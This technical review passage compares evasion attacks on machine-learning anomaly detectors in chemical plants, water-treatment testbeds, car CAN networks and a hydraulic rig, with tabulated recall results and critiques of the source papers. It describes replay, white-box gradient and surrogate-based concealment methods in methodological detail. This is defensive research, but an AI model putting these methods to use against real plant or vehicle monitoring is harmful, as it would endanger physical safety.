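The evaluators tried this on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, with 52 measured or controlled variables and 17 types of anomaly. The two detectors were a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step, and a convolutional network. Both were classifiers trained on labelled anomalies, unlike detectors that learn from normal data alone. The white-box attack moved every feature in small steps along the sign of the gradient, up to 100 times, and stopped changing a sample once the detector classified it as normal. A random forest and a second tree-based model, XGBoost, served as support models, and the evaluators discarded a sample when both classified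 it as normal.

| | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous samples attacked | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Passed as normal after the attack | 3,007,479 | 2,652,192 |
| Discarded as harmless | 462,023 (15%) | 270,110 (10%) |
| Remaining evasions | 2,545,456 | 2,382,082 |
| Median empirical robustness | 1.110 | 0.601 |

Without the filter, both detectors would have appeared about twice as robust, because the harmless samples tended to have the largest perturbations. Perales Gómez and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is the more robust of the two, because a typical evasion changed the sample by 111% of its original size, compared with 60% for the LSTM. But the attack got about 64% of the anomalies past the convolutional network and 60% past the LSTM, so the LSTM is more robust by evasion rate. Empirical robustness is averaged only over successful evasions, so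 it leaves out the anomalies the attack failed to hide, where the detector was strongest. It should therefore be reported together with the evasion rate.

The vote can also be wrong. The support models were weaker than the detectors they checked, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.844 and 0.781, compared with 0.976 and 0.929. A perturbation that fools the detector may also fool the support models, and the evaluator then discards a real evasion. A support model may also mistake harmless data for an anomaly, and the evaluator then keeps it. The paper acknowledges that different support models can give different results, and recommends models whose design differs substantially from the detector's.

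An altered sample may be impossible in practice even if it still looks anomalous. Zaro checked eight arithmetic relations that every real flow satisfies, for example that bytes per second equal total bytes divided by duration. Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke at least one. Zaro then repeated the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step, and the results changed only a little. Worst-case recall at limits up to 0.2 rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the convolutional network and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for a transformer. Recalculating the features makes the flows consistent, but it does not show that an attacker could send packets that produce them, or that those packets would still do harm.

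The right check depends on what the attacker changes. A vote of support models suits an attacker who alters the harmful action itself, such as the position of a valve. The water-plant attacker falsifies only the readings, so the replayed (0.5, 0.5) from the two-sensor example is a complete success for that attacker, but the vote would wrongly discard it.

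## Water plant detectors attacked with full knowledge and with none

In 2020, Erba and colleagues attacked the same water-plant detectors with full knowledge of the model and with almost none, and measured the fall in recall and the computing time. Replaying old readings worked at least as well as an attack that used full knowledge when the attacker could alter every sensor, but it often made the anomalies easier to detect when the attacker could alter only some of them.

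### The plants, the detector and the three attacks

The BATADAL dataset, from a competition held in 2016 and 2017, contains simulated data from a town's water network. Its 43 signals include tank levels, pressures, and the flow and status of pumps, and they cover a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The WADI dataset comes from a real testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It contains readings taken every second from 82 sensors, over 14 days of normal operation and two further days with 15 attacks.

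Most of the original BATADAL attacks already conceal their effects by replaying or offsetting readings, according to *PIA* (2026), which still uses the benchmark. This made them unsuitable for this test, so Erba and colleagues simulated the attacks again without concealment, recording data every 15 minutes. Their starting recall is therefore not comparable with figures from the original data.

The main detector was an autoencoder with a threshold at the 99.5th percentile of its errors on normal data. To reduce false alarms, it averaged the error over the last 45 minutes on BATADAL and the last 60 seconds on WADI. Its false-alarm rate was about 1% on both datasets.

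In the replay attack, the attacker sends the detector normal readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day. The white-box attack finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries values from that sensor's normal range, and keeps the one that reduces the total error most. It repeats this until the detector would accept the readings or the attempts run out. The attack uses the detector's errors but not its gradients.

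In the other black-box attack, the attacker trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings. The autoencoder turns anomalous readings into ones that resemble normal operation, and the attacker forwards these instead. The attacker never queries the detector but has a full set of normal recordings in the main test, so "no knowledge" means only no knowledge of the model.

### When the attacker controls every sensor

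| | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Recall before the attack | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Recall after replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| Recall after white-box search | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Recall after black-box autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Time per reading, white-box search | 2.28 s | 0.60 s |
| Time per reading, black-box autoencoder | 0.002 s | 0.005 s |

Replay did so well because the plant really produced those readings, all at the same moment. They already fit the relationships between sensors that the detector learned, so knowing the model adds little. The white-box search starts from anomalous readings and has to correct them one sensor at a time. Erba and colleagues also limited it to 200 attempts on BATADAL and 300 on WADI, to balance its effect against its running time. The 0.14 on BATADAL therefore reflects this particular search, and an attacker with full knowledge could have used replay instead.

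Knowing the threshold changed how the white-box attack behaved. In one WADI example, its search stopped with the error just below the threshold, while the black-box autoencoder brought the error close to zero. A slightly lower threshold would probably have caught the white-box attack but not the black-box one.

Replay needs no computation, and the black-box autoencoder was over 1,000 times faster than the search on BATADAL and about 120 times faster on WADI. The difference hardly matters on BATADAL, where the attacker has 15 minutes between readings, but on WADI the attacker has one second. The search took 0.60 seconds on average there, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so it probably took too long on some readings. The black-box times exclude training, which took 36 seconds for BATADAL and about eight minutes for WADI on a laptop, but the attacker can do this in advance.

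### When the attacker controls only some sensors

Erba and colleagues then let the attacker read everything but alter only a chosen number of sensors. Erba (2023), in *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a doctoral thesis, gives the same results in full. A selection shows how differently the attacks respond to the limit:

| Dataset | Sensors altered | Replay | White-box search | Black-box autoencoder |
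|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL (0.60 before) | 40 of 43 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| | 35 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| | 20 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| | 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| WADI (0.68 before) | 70 of 82 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| | 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| | 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| | 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Partial replay mixes old readings with current ones. Suppose the attacker replays a steady tank level while an unaltered flow sensor shows a pump filling the tank. Each reading is normal by itself, but the two did not appear together in the detector's training data, so the reconstruction error rises. The other two attacks avoid most of this problem because they adjust the altered readings to fit the current state of the plant.

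According to the paper's summary, replay increases alarms when the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors, but some of its results don't fit this rule. On BATADAL, replay cut recall from 0.60 to 0.25 when the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 sensors, or 93%. On WADI, it raised recall when the attacker altered between 15 and 60 sensors, but lowered it at 10 or fewer and at 70 or more. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a study of attacks on industrial networks, still cites the 95% figure.

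The choice of sensors may also have weakened the replay attack. For each limit, the replay attacker got the sensors that the white-box search had altered most often. Erba and colleagues regard this as a strong replay attacker, but sensors that work well when a search alters them one at a time may not form a consistent group when replayed.

A more realistic test gave the attacker control of all the sensors connected to one controller, the industrial computer that runs part of the plant. On BATADAL, replay then reduced recall to 0.36, and the white-box and black-box attacks both reduced it to 0.34. Replay worked far better here than with 35 hand-picked sensors, probably because sensors on the same controller depend mostly on each other, so replaying them together breaks fewer relationships.

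On WADI, recall in the one-controller case was 0.64 under replay, 0.12 under the white-box search and 0.36 under the black-box autoencoder. The paper's text describes the 0.64 as an increase, and the appendix table confirms the number, but recall was 0.68 before the attack, so replay lowered it slightly. When the black-box attacker was also limited to reading that controller's sensors, recall was 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. The attack was therefore weaker without readings from the rest of the plant, but it still worked.

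Limiting the attacker's recordings had a modest effect too. With 5% of the normal data, the black-box attack on all sensors reduced recall on BATADAL to 0.22, compared with 0.14 using all the data. For WADI, where 5% is about 16 hours, the main text gives 0.24 and the appendix text gives 0.50. The 0.24 figure is more plausible, because the appendix also explains why the attack on WADI improved with less data, and the thesis repeats 0.24. Erba and colleagues drew these samples at random. If the readings were spread across the recording period, they would cover more operating conditions than 16 hours of continuous eavesdropping.

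### Transfer and a live test

The black-box autoencoder does not depend on the target's design, so Erba and colleagues could use it unchanged against two other BATADAL detectors. One was an LSTM that used the last eight readings, and the other was a convolutional network that used the last two. When the attacker controlled all sensors, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the convolutional network. Full replay reduced recall to zero for both, but replaying 25 sensors raised it to 0.89 and 0.96, respectively.

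This is good evidence that the attack did not exploit a quirk of one network. But all three detectors learned from the same kind of normal data and used reconstruction or prediction error, so it is weak evidence about detectors that work in other ways.

Erba and colleagues also ran the autoencoder detector live on the WADI testbed, where 62 sensors reported every ten seconds. They carried out five physical manipulations lasting between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of them without concealment and none when the attacker used either the white-box search or the black-box autoencoder on all sensors. Both attacks are therefore fast enough to use on a running plant, at least at that reporting rate. Four detected manipulations are too few to estimate a success rate, since an attack that hid only half of all anomalies would still hide all four one time in 16.

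### Simple attacks on six detectors

Replay had failed when it broke the relationships between sensors, which was a reason to test other kinds of consistency separately. Erba did this with two more attacks that need no knowledge of the model. One replays normal readings in shuffled order, so the readings at each moment are plausible but their sequence is not. The other freezes every sensor at its last value before the anomaly, which keeps the readings consistent with each other but removes their usual variation.

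The six detectors included the autoencoder, the LSTM and the convolutional network. The other three were an autoregressive model, PASAD and SFIG. The autoregressive model forecasts one sensor's readings from its recent values. PASAD also follows one sensor, and compares the recent shape of its signal with normal patterns. SFIG extracts rules that always hold in normal data, such as relations between a valve's position and a sensor reading. The attacker could alter all of a detector's inputs.

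| Detector (BATADAL) | Recall before | Shuffled replay | Frozen readings | Black-box autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.07 |
| PASAD | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| SFIG | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| LSTM | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| Convolutional network | 0.70 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.19 |

Freezing the readings defeated every detector except PASAD, which became better at finding the anomalies. PASAD was weak against shuffled replay because it had learned the signal's usual distribution but not how the signal changes over time. Against every detector, one of the simple attacks did better than, or about as well as, the trained black-box network. The LSTM most clearly checked the order of the readings, since it kept more than half its recall when they were shuffled.

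Partial replay, which had failed against autoencoders, worked well against the rule-based detector. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) reports that falsifying 4 of BATADAL's 43 sensors, by replay or with constant values, cut the detector's recall to 0.0137. Testing an attack on one family of detectors can therefore give the wrong idea of how dangerous it is to another.

Erba then combined a linear model of the plant with a check for unusually low variation. This detector found 61% of the original anomalies, every shuffled or frozen one, and 96% of those altered by the black-box autoencoder. It did worse against replay attacks once the attacker controlled 30 or more sensors. Erba excluded white-box attackers from this test, so the results do not show how well the detector would withstand an adaptive attack.

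### Full knowledge against detectors without neural networks

In *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2023) extended white-box testing to five detectors that are not neural networks, using data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed in Singapore. They tested the autoregressive model, PASAD, SFIG, a linear model of the plant, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around normal data.

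Many of these detectors evaluate a series of recent readings, but the attacker can alter only the newest one because the detector has already received the rest. SFIG was also difficult to attack because its rules either hold or fail, which leaves no error to minimise. Erba and Tippenhauer instead measured how far the readings were from values that would satisfy the broken rule.

The thesis compares the results with plain replay. The white-box figures below are for an attacker who alters readings only when the detector would flag them during a real anomaly.

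| Detector (SWaT) | Recall before | After replay | After white-box | Samples altered by replay | Samples altered by white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 0.288 | 0.091 | 0 | 541 | 74 |
| Linear plant model | 0.694 | 0.004 | 0.046 | 53,863 | 37,385 |
| SVM | 0.634 | 0 | 0 | 53,897 | 34,187 |
| PASAD | 0.641 | 0.100 | 0.006 | 53,859 | 24,842 |
| SFIG | 0.681 | 0 | 0.002 | 53,863 | 36,704 |

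Attacks with full knowledge lowered recall further than replay attacks for only two of the five detectors. Their main advantage was that they altered fewer samples (sets of readings taken at one time). But for the linear model, the SVM and SFIG, the share of samples altered equals the detector's original recall. In one case, the attacker altered 34,187 of 53,897 samples, or 63.4%. With these detectors, the attacker saved effort simply by leaving alone the anomalies that the detector would have missed anyway.

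The attacker needs the detector's verdicts for that saving, but not its parameters. In another version of the test, the white-box attacker also altered the anomalies that the detector would have missed. It then altered about as many samples as the replay attacker did against the autoregressive model, the linear model and the SVM, but still about a quarter fewer against PASAD. The two versions are the same for SFIG, because the attack has nothing to correct unless a rule is broken. A fairer comparison would have given the replay attacker the verdicts too. For PASAD and the autoregressive model, the saving was larger than the missed anomalies explain, probably because one falsified reading also affects the detector's later verdicts.

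Knowledge of the model had a larger effect on the number of sensors altered. Against SFIG, the white-box attack altered 2.8 of 51 signals on average, compared with 28.4 for replay, and against the linear model it altered 2.9 of 25, compared with 21.4. Against the SVM, which uses only three tank levels, it altered no fewer signals than replay. Computing a change took at most about 0.35 seconds on average, within the one second between SWaT readings.

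### Attacks that face more than one defence

A real plant may also have rule checkers, which raise an alarm when sensors and actuators violate known relationships. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked a recurrent neural network detector combined with rule checkers on SWaT and WADI. The attacker knew everything about the network but could see only whether the rule checkers passed a given input. The attack used the network's gradients to fool it, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find actuator values that also satisfied the rules. It reduced the detectors' accuracy by about 50% on average while evading the rule checkers.

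This attacker is white-box towards one defence and black-box towards the other, so a single label would describe only half of the set-up. Jia and colleagues also trained the detectors on altered samples, but this generally helped only when the alterations were large. Erba and colleagues had argued that such training does not apply to a detector that learns from normal data alone.

An attacker's knowledge can also vary by degree. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates an attacker whose model of the plant is wrong by up to 10% in either direction. It runs 10,201 simulations, varying both this error and the strength of the attack. It finds PASAD more sensitive to subtle, gradual deviations than CUSUM, a standard method that adds up small errors over time. Unlike a comparison of full knowledge with none, this kind of test can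 show how accurate an attacker's knowledge has to be.

### What each attack contributed

Better training cannot enable a detector to catch full replay, because every reading it receives is a genuine record of normal operation and the data contain no sign of the anomaly. The defender needs something the attacker cannot falsify, such as a protected sensor or authenticated signals, which Erba and colleagues say would prevent the attack at the process level but add cost.

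An attacker using the white-box search might need access to only a few sensors. Altering four well-chosen WADI sensors reduced recall to 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the black-box autoencoder and 0.44 for replay with the same number of sensors. With the black-box autoencoder, an attacker could adapt to the plant's current state within milliseconds without knowing which network was in use.

An evaluator who ran only one of these attacks could easily have overestimated the detector's robustness. On BATADAL, replaying 20 sensors left recall at 0.93, while the white-box search, also limited to 20 sensors, reduced it to 0.22. With all 43 sensors, the detector still found 14% of the anomalies under the white-box search, but replay hid them all.

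## Car network detectors attacked at three levels of knowledge

The water-plant experiments compared attackers who had full knowledge of a detector with attackers who had almost none. In the 2025 car study, Longari and colleagues added a grey-box attacker, who has the detector's training data but not its architecture or parameters. White-box attacks lowered recall by far the most. The individual results suggest that having the training data helps an attacker more than the published averages imply. Those averages are nearly equal for grey-box and black-box attacks, but one of the tables behind them probably uses the wrong starting recall.

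### The detectors and the traffic

Each message on the CAN bus carries an identifier and up to 64 bits of data. The bus has no built-in encryption or authentication, so an attacker who has compromised one control unit can send messages that appear to come from another.

Longari and colleagues tested six detectors that examine the content of messages rather than their timing. Two are autoencoders. The simpler one, FFNN (feed-forward neural network), rebuilds one message at a time, while CANdito rebuilds a window of 40 consecutive messages and is the most complex of the six. The other four predict each message from the 39 before it. They are a short and a long LSTM, and a short and a long network of gated recurrent units (GRUs), a lighter alternative to the LSTM.

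Most of the results come from ReCAN, a dataset of traffic recorded in a real car, an Alfa Romeo Giulia. It contains no attacks, so the researchers added five kinds of synthetic intrusion to the messages of 12 identifiers:

- Fuzzy intrusions fill the signals with random values.
- Continuous change moves one signal gradually to a random value over 25 messages.
- Change to minimum does the same but always ends at zero.
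- Masquerade replay replaces 25 messages with older genuine ones.
- Injection replay inserts older genuine messages among the current ones.

Before any evasion, the detectors had the following recall:

| Intrusion | FFNN | CANdito | Four predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Continuous change | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.62–0.63 |
| Change to minimum | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.51–0.56 |
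| Injection replay | 0 | 0.42 | 0.54–0.69 |
| Masquerade replay | 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.21–0.27 |

FFNN misses replays because it processes one message at a time, and each replayed message is genuine. The predictors' precision (the share of their alarms that were correct) was only 0.14 to 0.52 on these intrusions, so their starting recall came with many false alarms. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) studies both false alarms and missed attacks, using another car traffic dataset, ROAD.

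The second dataset, Car Hacking, contains intrusions carried out on a moving vehicle. Longari and colleagues used the two types that falsify the engine speed and the gear. All six detectors caught every one of these intrusions before the researchers modified them to evade detection.

### Three gradient attacks and one measure of change

All three evasion algorithms adjust the malicious messages step by step to lower the anomaly score, and round each result to a value the signal can hold. Two are variants of the basic iterative method (BIM). Step-decay BIM changes every field it alters by the same amount, and shrinks this amount at each step. L2 BIM instead fixes the total length of the step, so fields where the score has a steeper slope change more. DeepFool uses the score and its slope to estimate the distance to the threshold, then tries to move the score just past it.

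The researchers measure perturbation as the average L∞ over the malicious messages, with every field scaled from 0 to 1, and call this aggregate perturbation (AP). *Evaluating the Robustness of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems against Evasion Attacks*, an earlier study by the same group (Longari, Noseda and colleagues), counted altered bits. That count is a poor measure of how far a signal moves, because flipping the first bit of an eight-bit number changes it by half its range, while flipping the last bit hardly changes it. AP avoids this problem, but because it is an average, it can hide uneven changes. An attack that alters one message in ten by 0.5 has the same AP as one that alters every message by 0.05.

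### Surrogates against targets

Longari and colleagues crafted altered messages against each of the six detectors and tested them on all six, giving 36 pairs of surrogate (the detector used to craft the messages) and target. When all the detectors were trained on the same data, the six pairs in which the surrogate is the target itself are white-box, and the other 30 are grey-box. For the black-box test, the researchers trained the surrogates on a separate part of the recordings and repeated the comparison.

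A few cells for continuous change, with L2 BIM as the algorithm, show how the grids work:

| Surrogate | Target | Recall before | Surrogate has the target's data | Surrogate has separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long LSTM | Long LSTM | 0.63 | 0.12 (white-box) | 0.48 |
| Long LSTM | Short LSTM | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Long LSTM | CANdito | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| CANdito | Long LSTM | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

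The long LSTM was a useful surrogate against every target tested, though much less useful with separate data. CANdito was nearly useless as a surrogate.

On ReCAN, the largest fall in recall in the grids was 60 percentage points for white-box attacks, 39 for grey-box and 43 for black-box. The 60-point fall came from DeepFool on fuzzy intrusions against the long LSTM, with an AP of 0.76, so a typical message had a field that moved by three quarters of its range. Fuzzy messages are already random and often serve only to probe a system. Such a large change may therefore matter little to the attacker, though it would ruin a message meant to set a particular speed.

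The averages cover all seven intrusions, including the two from Car Hacking:

| Average fall in recall (points) | Step-decay BIM | L2 BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 7.8 | 20.1 | 30.9 |
| Grey-box | 0.8 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| Black-box | 2.0 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

Longari and colleagues conclude that having only the training data is closer to knowing nothing than to knowing the exact model. DeepFool's lead comes partly from the Car Hacking dataset, where neither version of BIM lowered recall. DeepFool also made larger changes, with an average AP of 0.17 in the white-box test, compared with 0.08 for L2 BIM and 0.02 for step-decay BIM.

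### Why black-box attacks could beat grey-box attacks

The largest black-box fall (43 points) exceeds the largest grey-box fall (39), even though black-box attackers know less about the detector. The 43-point fall comes from a single cell in the change-to-minimum table, for an L2 BIM attack on the FFNN detector using an FFNN surrogate trained on separate data.

In this study, the grey-box attacker's surrogate always has the same data as the target but a different architecture, because a surrogate that shared both would be the same model and the cell would count as white-box. The black-box attacker's surrogate always has different data, but in six of the 36 cells it happens to share the target's architecture. Neither attacker knows everything the other knows, so grey-box attacks are not guaranteed to do better.

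Picking the best black-box result also credits the attacker with some knowledge of the detector, since an attacker with none could not tell which surrogate matched it. Among pairs with different architectures, the largest black-box drop is 27 points, from a long LSTM surrogate against FFNN on fuzzy intrusions. The largest grey-box drop is still 39 points.

The cell that gives the 43 is strange in another way. Training the surrogate on separate data usually weakened the attack a great deal, even when the architecture was the same, but for change to minimum it made almost no difference:

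| Fall in recall with L2 BIM (points) | White-box | Same architecture, separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous change, FFNN | 35.7 | 7.9 |
| Continuous change, long LSTM | 50.2 | 14.5 |
| Change to minimum, FFNN | 43.7 | 43.1 |
| Change to minimum, long LSTM | 40.3 | 37.8 |

The two intrusions differ only in the signal's final value, so it is hard to see why separate data should matter for one and not the other. The surrogates for change to minimum may have been less separate from their targets than intended. Longari and colleagues do not discuss the difference in results. They write that sharing an architecture gives no noticeable advantage when the training data differ, which fits the other intrusions but not the one that produced their largest black-box result.

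### When recall rose under attack

In some cases the attack made the intrusion easier to detect. FFNN detected none of the injected replays before perturbation and up to 7% of them afterwards. Longari and colleagues explain that altering a copy of a genuine message can make it different enough to be noticed. This is convincing because exact copies were the only messages FFNN could never flag.

The largest rises in recall are in the change-to-minimum table, among the pairs trained on the same data. With CANdito as the surrogate and step-decay BIM as the algorithm, recall rose by 12 to 17 points for the four predictors, including from 0.53 to 0.67 for the short LSTM. The authors attribute such rises to autoencoders being poor surrogates for attacking predictors. But the AP in this row rounds to 0.00, so the attack hardly changed the messages, and even with a poor surrogate, recall should have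 stayed about the same.

A tiny average change does not settle the question by itself. In one Car Hacking table, an AP of 0.00 goes with a fall of 85 points. Several other results, however, suggest that the "before" and "after" figures for change to minimum came from different runs:

- CANdito's own recall stayed at 0.78 in the same row, so the algorithm apparently found no way past its own target.
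- For fuzzy intrusions and continuous change, the same surrogate and algorithm also had an AP of 0.00, and no detector's recall moved.
- For the other four intrusions, surrogates that achieve nothing leave each target at the same recall in both grids. For change to minimum, CANdito with step-decay BIM leaves the short LSTM at 0.67 in one grid and 0.56 in the other.
- In the group's previous paper, Cerracchio, Longari and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Evasion Attacks Against Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, all the detectors found change to minimum slightly easier to catch than continuous change. The 2025 baselines reverse this order for the predictors, but a starting recall of 0.67 or 0.68 would restore it.

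The most likely explanation is that the predictors caught about two thirds of the unaltered messages in this test, and that the published baseline of 0.51 to 0.56 comes from another run. This is an inference, because the paper gives only one baseline for each detector and intrusion.

If the starting recall was 0.67 or 0.68, the table understates how well the attacks worked. White-box L2 BIM would have lowered the predictors' recall by 49 to 53 points, rather than the published 32 to 40. That would be close to the 45 to 50 points for continuous change, as expected for such similar intrusions. The error would also affect the averages. For step-decay BIM, the published average fall is 0.8 points for the grey-box attack and 2.0 for the black-box attack. Excluding the change-to-minimum intrusion, the averages are 2.3 and 1.6, which makes the grey-box attack the stronger one.

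### What the training data was worth

A fairer comparison leaves out change to minimum and uses only the four predictors, which resemble each other enough that no pair is hopeless from the start. It also separates black-box pairs that share an architecture from those that do not. Averaged over the other four ReCAN intrusions, the published cells give these falls in recall, in points:

| Surrogate | Step-decay BIM | L2 BIM | DeepFool |
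|---|---|---|---|
| The detector itself (white-box) | 15.4 | 32.5 | 38.8 |
| Different architecture, same data (grey-box) | 7.3 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Same architecture, separate data (black-box) | 4.3 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Different architecture, separate data (black-box) | 4.1 | 8.3 | 14.7 |

With L2 BIM, having the target's training data doubled the effect of a surrogate with a different architecture, from 8.3 points to 16.6. With DeepFool the gain was much smaller. Matching the architecture added at most about a point when the data differed, which supports the paper's view on architecture. The paper's broader conclusion holds only in part. The grey-box attacker was still much weaker than the white-box one, but the training data clearly helped with both versions of BIM.

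These figures measure transfer between four closely related networks. The separate data also came from the same car and the same collection of recordings, so an attacker with recordings only from another car of the same model might get worse results than any in the table.

### Why CANdito was hard to evade

CANdito kept the highest recall of the six detectors at every level of attacker knowledge. In the white-box test, its average recall over all intrusions was 0.71, compared with 0.45 to 0.49 for the predictors and 0.35 for FFNN. CANdito and FFNN are both autoencoders, so being an autoencoder is not enough to make a detector robust. FFNN's average is low partly because it misses replays even without an adversarial attack, but white-box L2 BIM also cut its recall on fuzzy intrusions by 49 points.

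The difference probably arises because a predictor forecasts the newest message from earlier ones, so the attacker only has to move that message towards a fixed target. CANdito rebuilds a window of messages from the input, so the target moves at every step, and the attacker has to alter all the malicious messages in the window at once. Cerracchio and colleagues found that this kept the attack algorithms from converging steadily. In the master's thesis on which their paper builds, *Exploring gradient-based evasion techniques against automotive intrusion detection systems*, Cerracchio (2023) stopped each attempt after 50 iterations, and a slow search is more likely to reach that limit.

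As a result, an attack on a simpler surrogate could do better against CANdito than an attack on CANdito itself. The 2024 paper compares the best white-box algorithm with messages crafted against a long LSTM trained on the same data:

| Intrusion | CANdito's recall before | After white-box attack | After transfer from LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masquerade replay | 0.662 | 0.573 | 0.568 |
| Continuous change | 0.920 | 0.884 | 0.854 |
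| Change to minimum | 0.927 | 0.916 | 0.885 |
| Fuzzy | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.990 |
| Injection replay | 0.727 | 0.658 | 0.559 |

Cerracchio and colleagues report that transfer did better on everything except fuzzy intrusions, but some of the differences are very small. CANdito judges whole windows, and its figures for masquerade replay match fractions of 192 windows, which would mean that it caught 110 after the white-box attack and 109 after the transfer. The result for injection replay is much more persuasive, and the 2025 study found the same. Transfer from the short LSTM using L2 BIM left CANdito with a recall of 0.21, compared with 0.29 after the best white-box attack. For masquerade replay, however, the white-box attack was clearly better in 2025, with a recall of 0.12 compared with 0.27 for the best transfer.

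The white-box attacker could use an LSTM surrogate too, so these results don't mean that knowing less is an advantage. CANdito's recall against a fully informed attacker is therefore at most the lower of the two figures.

The predictors probably work well as surrogates for the same reason that they are vulnerable as targets. An attack on a predictor pulls each message towards what the traffic would normally contain next, and other detectors trained on similar traffic should also classify such a message as normal. The attack algorithms rarely found an evasive message when they used CANdito as the surrogate, so there was little to transfer.

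### Different results on the second dataset

On the Car Hacking dataset, FFNN was by far the strongest surrogate. In the grey-box test on engine-speed intrusions, DeepFool with FFNN as its surrogate cut the recall of all four predictors from 1.0 to 0.15. Longari and colleagues suggest that the signals are simple and almost always constant, so even a very small network learns enough about them.

The text and tables disagree about some of these results. According to the text, no surrogate evaded CANdito on this dataset, but the table for falsified gear values lists CANdito's recall as 0.14 against messages crafted on FFNN. The text also describes FFNN as an excellent black-box surrogate for gear intrusions and a complete failure for engine speed, while the tables show the opposite. The Car Hacking figures are therefore weak evidence about particular detectors, but they do show that a ranking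 of surrogates on one dataset may not hold on another. Longari and colleagues also list dataset quality among the main influences on how well the attacks work.

### Whether the altered messages still have an effect

Hiding an injected message can also make it harmless. Longari and colleagues report that this often happened with continuous change and change to minimum. The algorithms pushed the falsified signal so far back towards normal that the message closely resembled the one the car would have sent.

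Cerracchio and colleagues found that messages became harmless mainly where AP exceeded 0.15. In the 2025 study's white-box test of continuous change against the two LSTMs, AP was between 0.22 and 0.25 for DeepFool and 0.13 for L2 BIM. Some of the largest falls in recall therefore probably include many harmless messages. For masquerade replay, L2 BIM had an AP of only about 0.05 or 0.06 against the predictors, but they had caught few of those intrusions even before the perturbation.

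Both papers assess the effect by comparing plots of a few example sequences. They do not count the messages that lost their meaning or remove them from the results, as Perales Gómez and colleagues did for the chemical plant. Doing so would be hard here, because the researchers had to infer the fields from how the bits change. They also had no test vehicle. In a real car, the control units would react to the altered messages, which would change later traffic.

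Recall per message can also overstate an attack's success. Against the long LSTM, white-box L2 BIM left recall on continuous change at 0.12, but an intrusion consists of 25 messages. If the detector caught each one independently with a probability of 0.12, it would flag at least one message in about 96% of intrusions. Real errors within a sequence are not independent, so the true share could be different. Still, Cerracchio found that in some cases the detector caught only a couple of the 25 messages. Whether those detections would reveal the attack depends on how many alarms the car ignores. The 2024 detectors flagged up to 4.7% of normal traffic, so a system that reacted to every alarm would be unusable.

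### Whether an attacker could prepare messages in advance

The main experiments assume that the attacker can predict the coming traffic and has unlimited computing time. Cerracchio estimated that crafting the messages takes up to roughly 100 times as long as the detector needs to check them, which is a serious obstacle on a bus where messages arrive continuously. Cerracchio and colleagues therefore tested whether sequences that had completely evaded a detector would also evade it at other points in the recorded traffic.

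Reuse often worked for two of the 12 identifiers, whose signals change slowly and stay near a few common values, so similar conditions recur often. For the other ten, the researchers found few suitable moments, and reuse worked reliably only when the preceding traffic was almost identical to the original. Successful cases had on average more than 37 matching messages in a row, out of the 39 that a predictor sees. The researchers could not say how dangerous this would be because they did not know what the two vulnerable identifiers control.

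The test covered only the four predictors. It left out FFNN, which ignores the order of messages and so isn't affected by timing, and CANdito, because too few sequences had completely evaded it for a repeat test.

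## Sensor network detectors under random faults and informed attacks

A detector that handles random sensor faults well can do much worse against an informed attacker. Sensors drift, stick and pick up noise even when no one attacks them, so a natural way to test a detector is to corrupt its inputs at random and count the alarms. However, an informed attacker deliberately chooses which sensors to alter and how, and random corruption rarely produces such coordinated changes.

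### Blind directions

*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) studies a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Models use these channels to predict the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator, while a detector checks that the channels are consistent with each other. The attacker controls a few channels and wants a model to report that a part is healthier than it is. Unlike the water-plant attackers, who hid an existing anomaly, this attacker causes harm through the false readings themselves.

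The detector summarises each channel with five statistics, which gives 85 numbers per operating cycle. It then computes r residuals, where r is called the residual dimension. Each residual is a combination of the 85 numbers that hardly varies in normal operation. The detector raises an alarm if the sum of the squared residuals exceeds a threshold.

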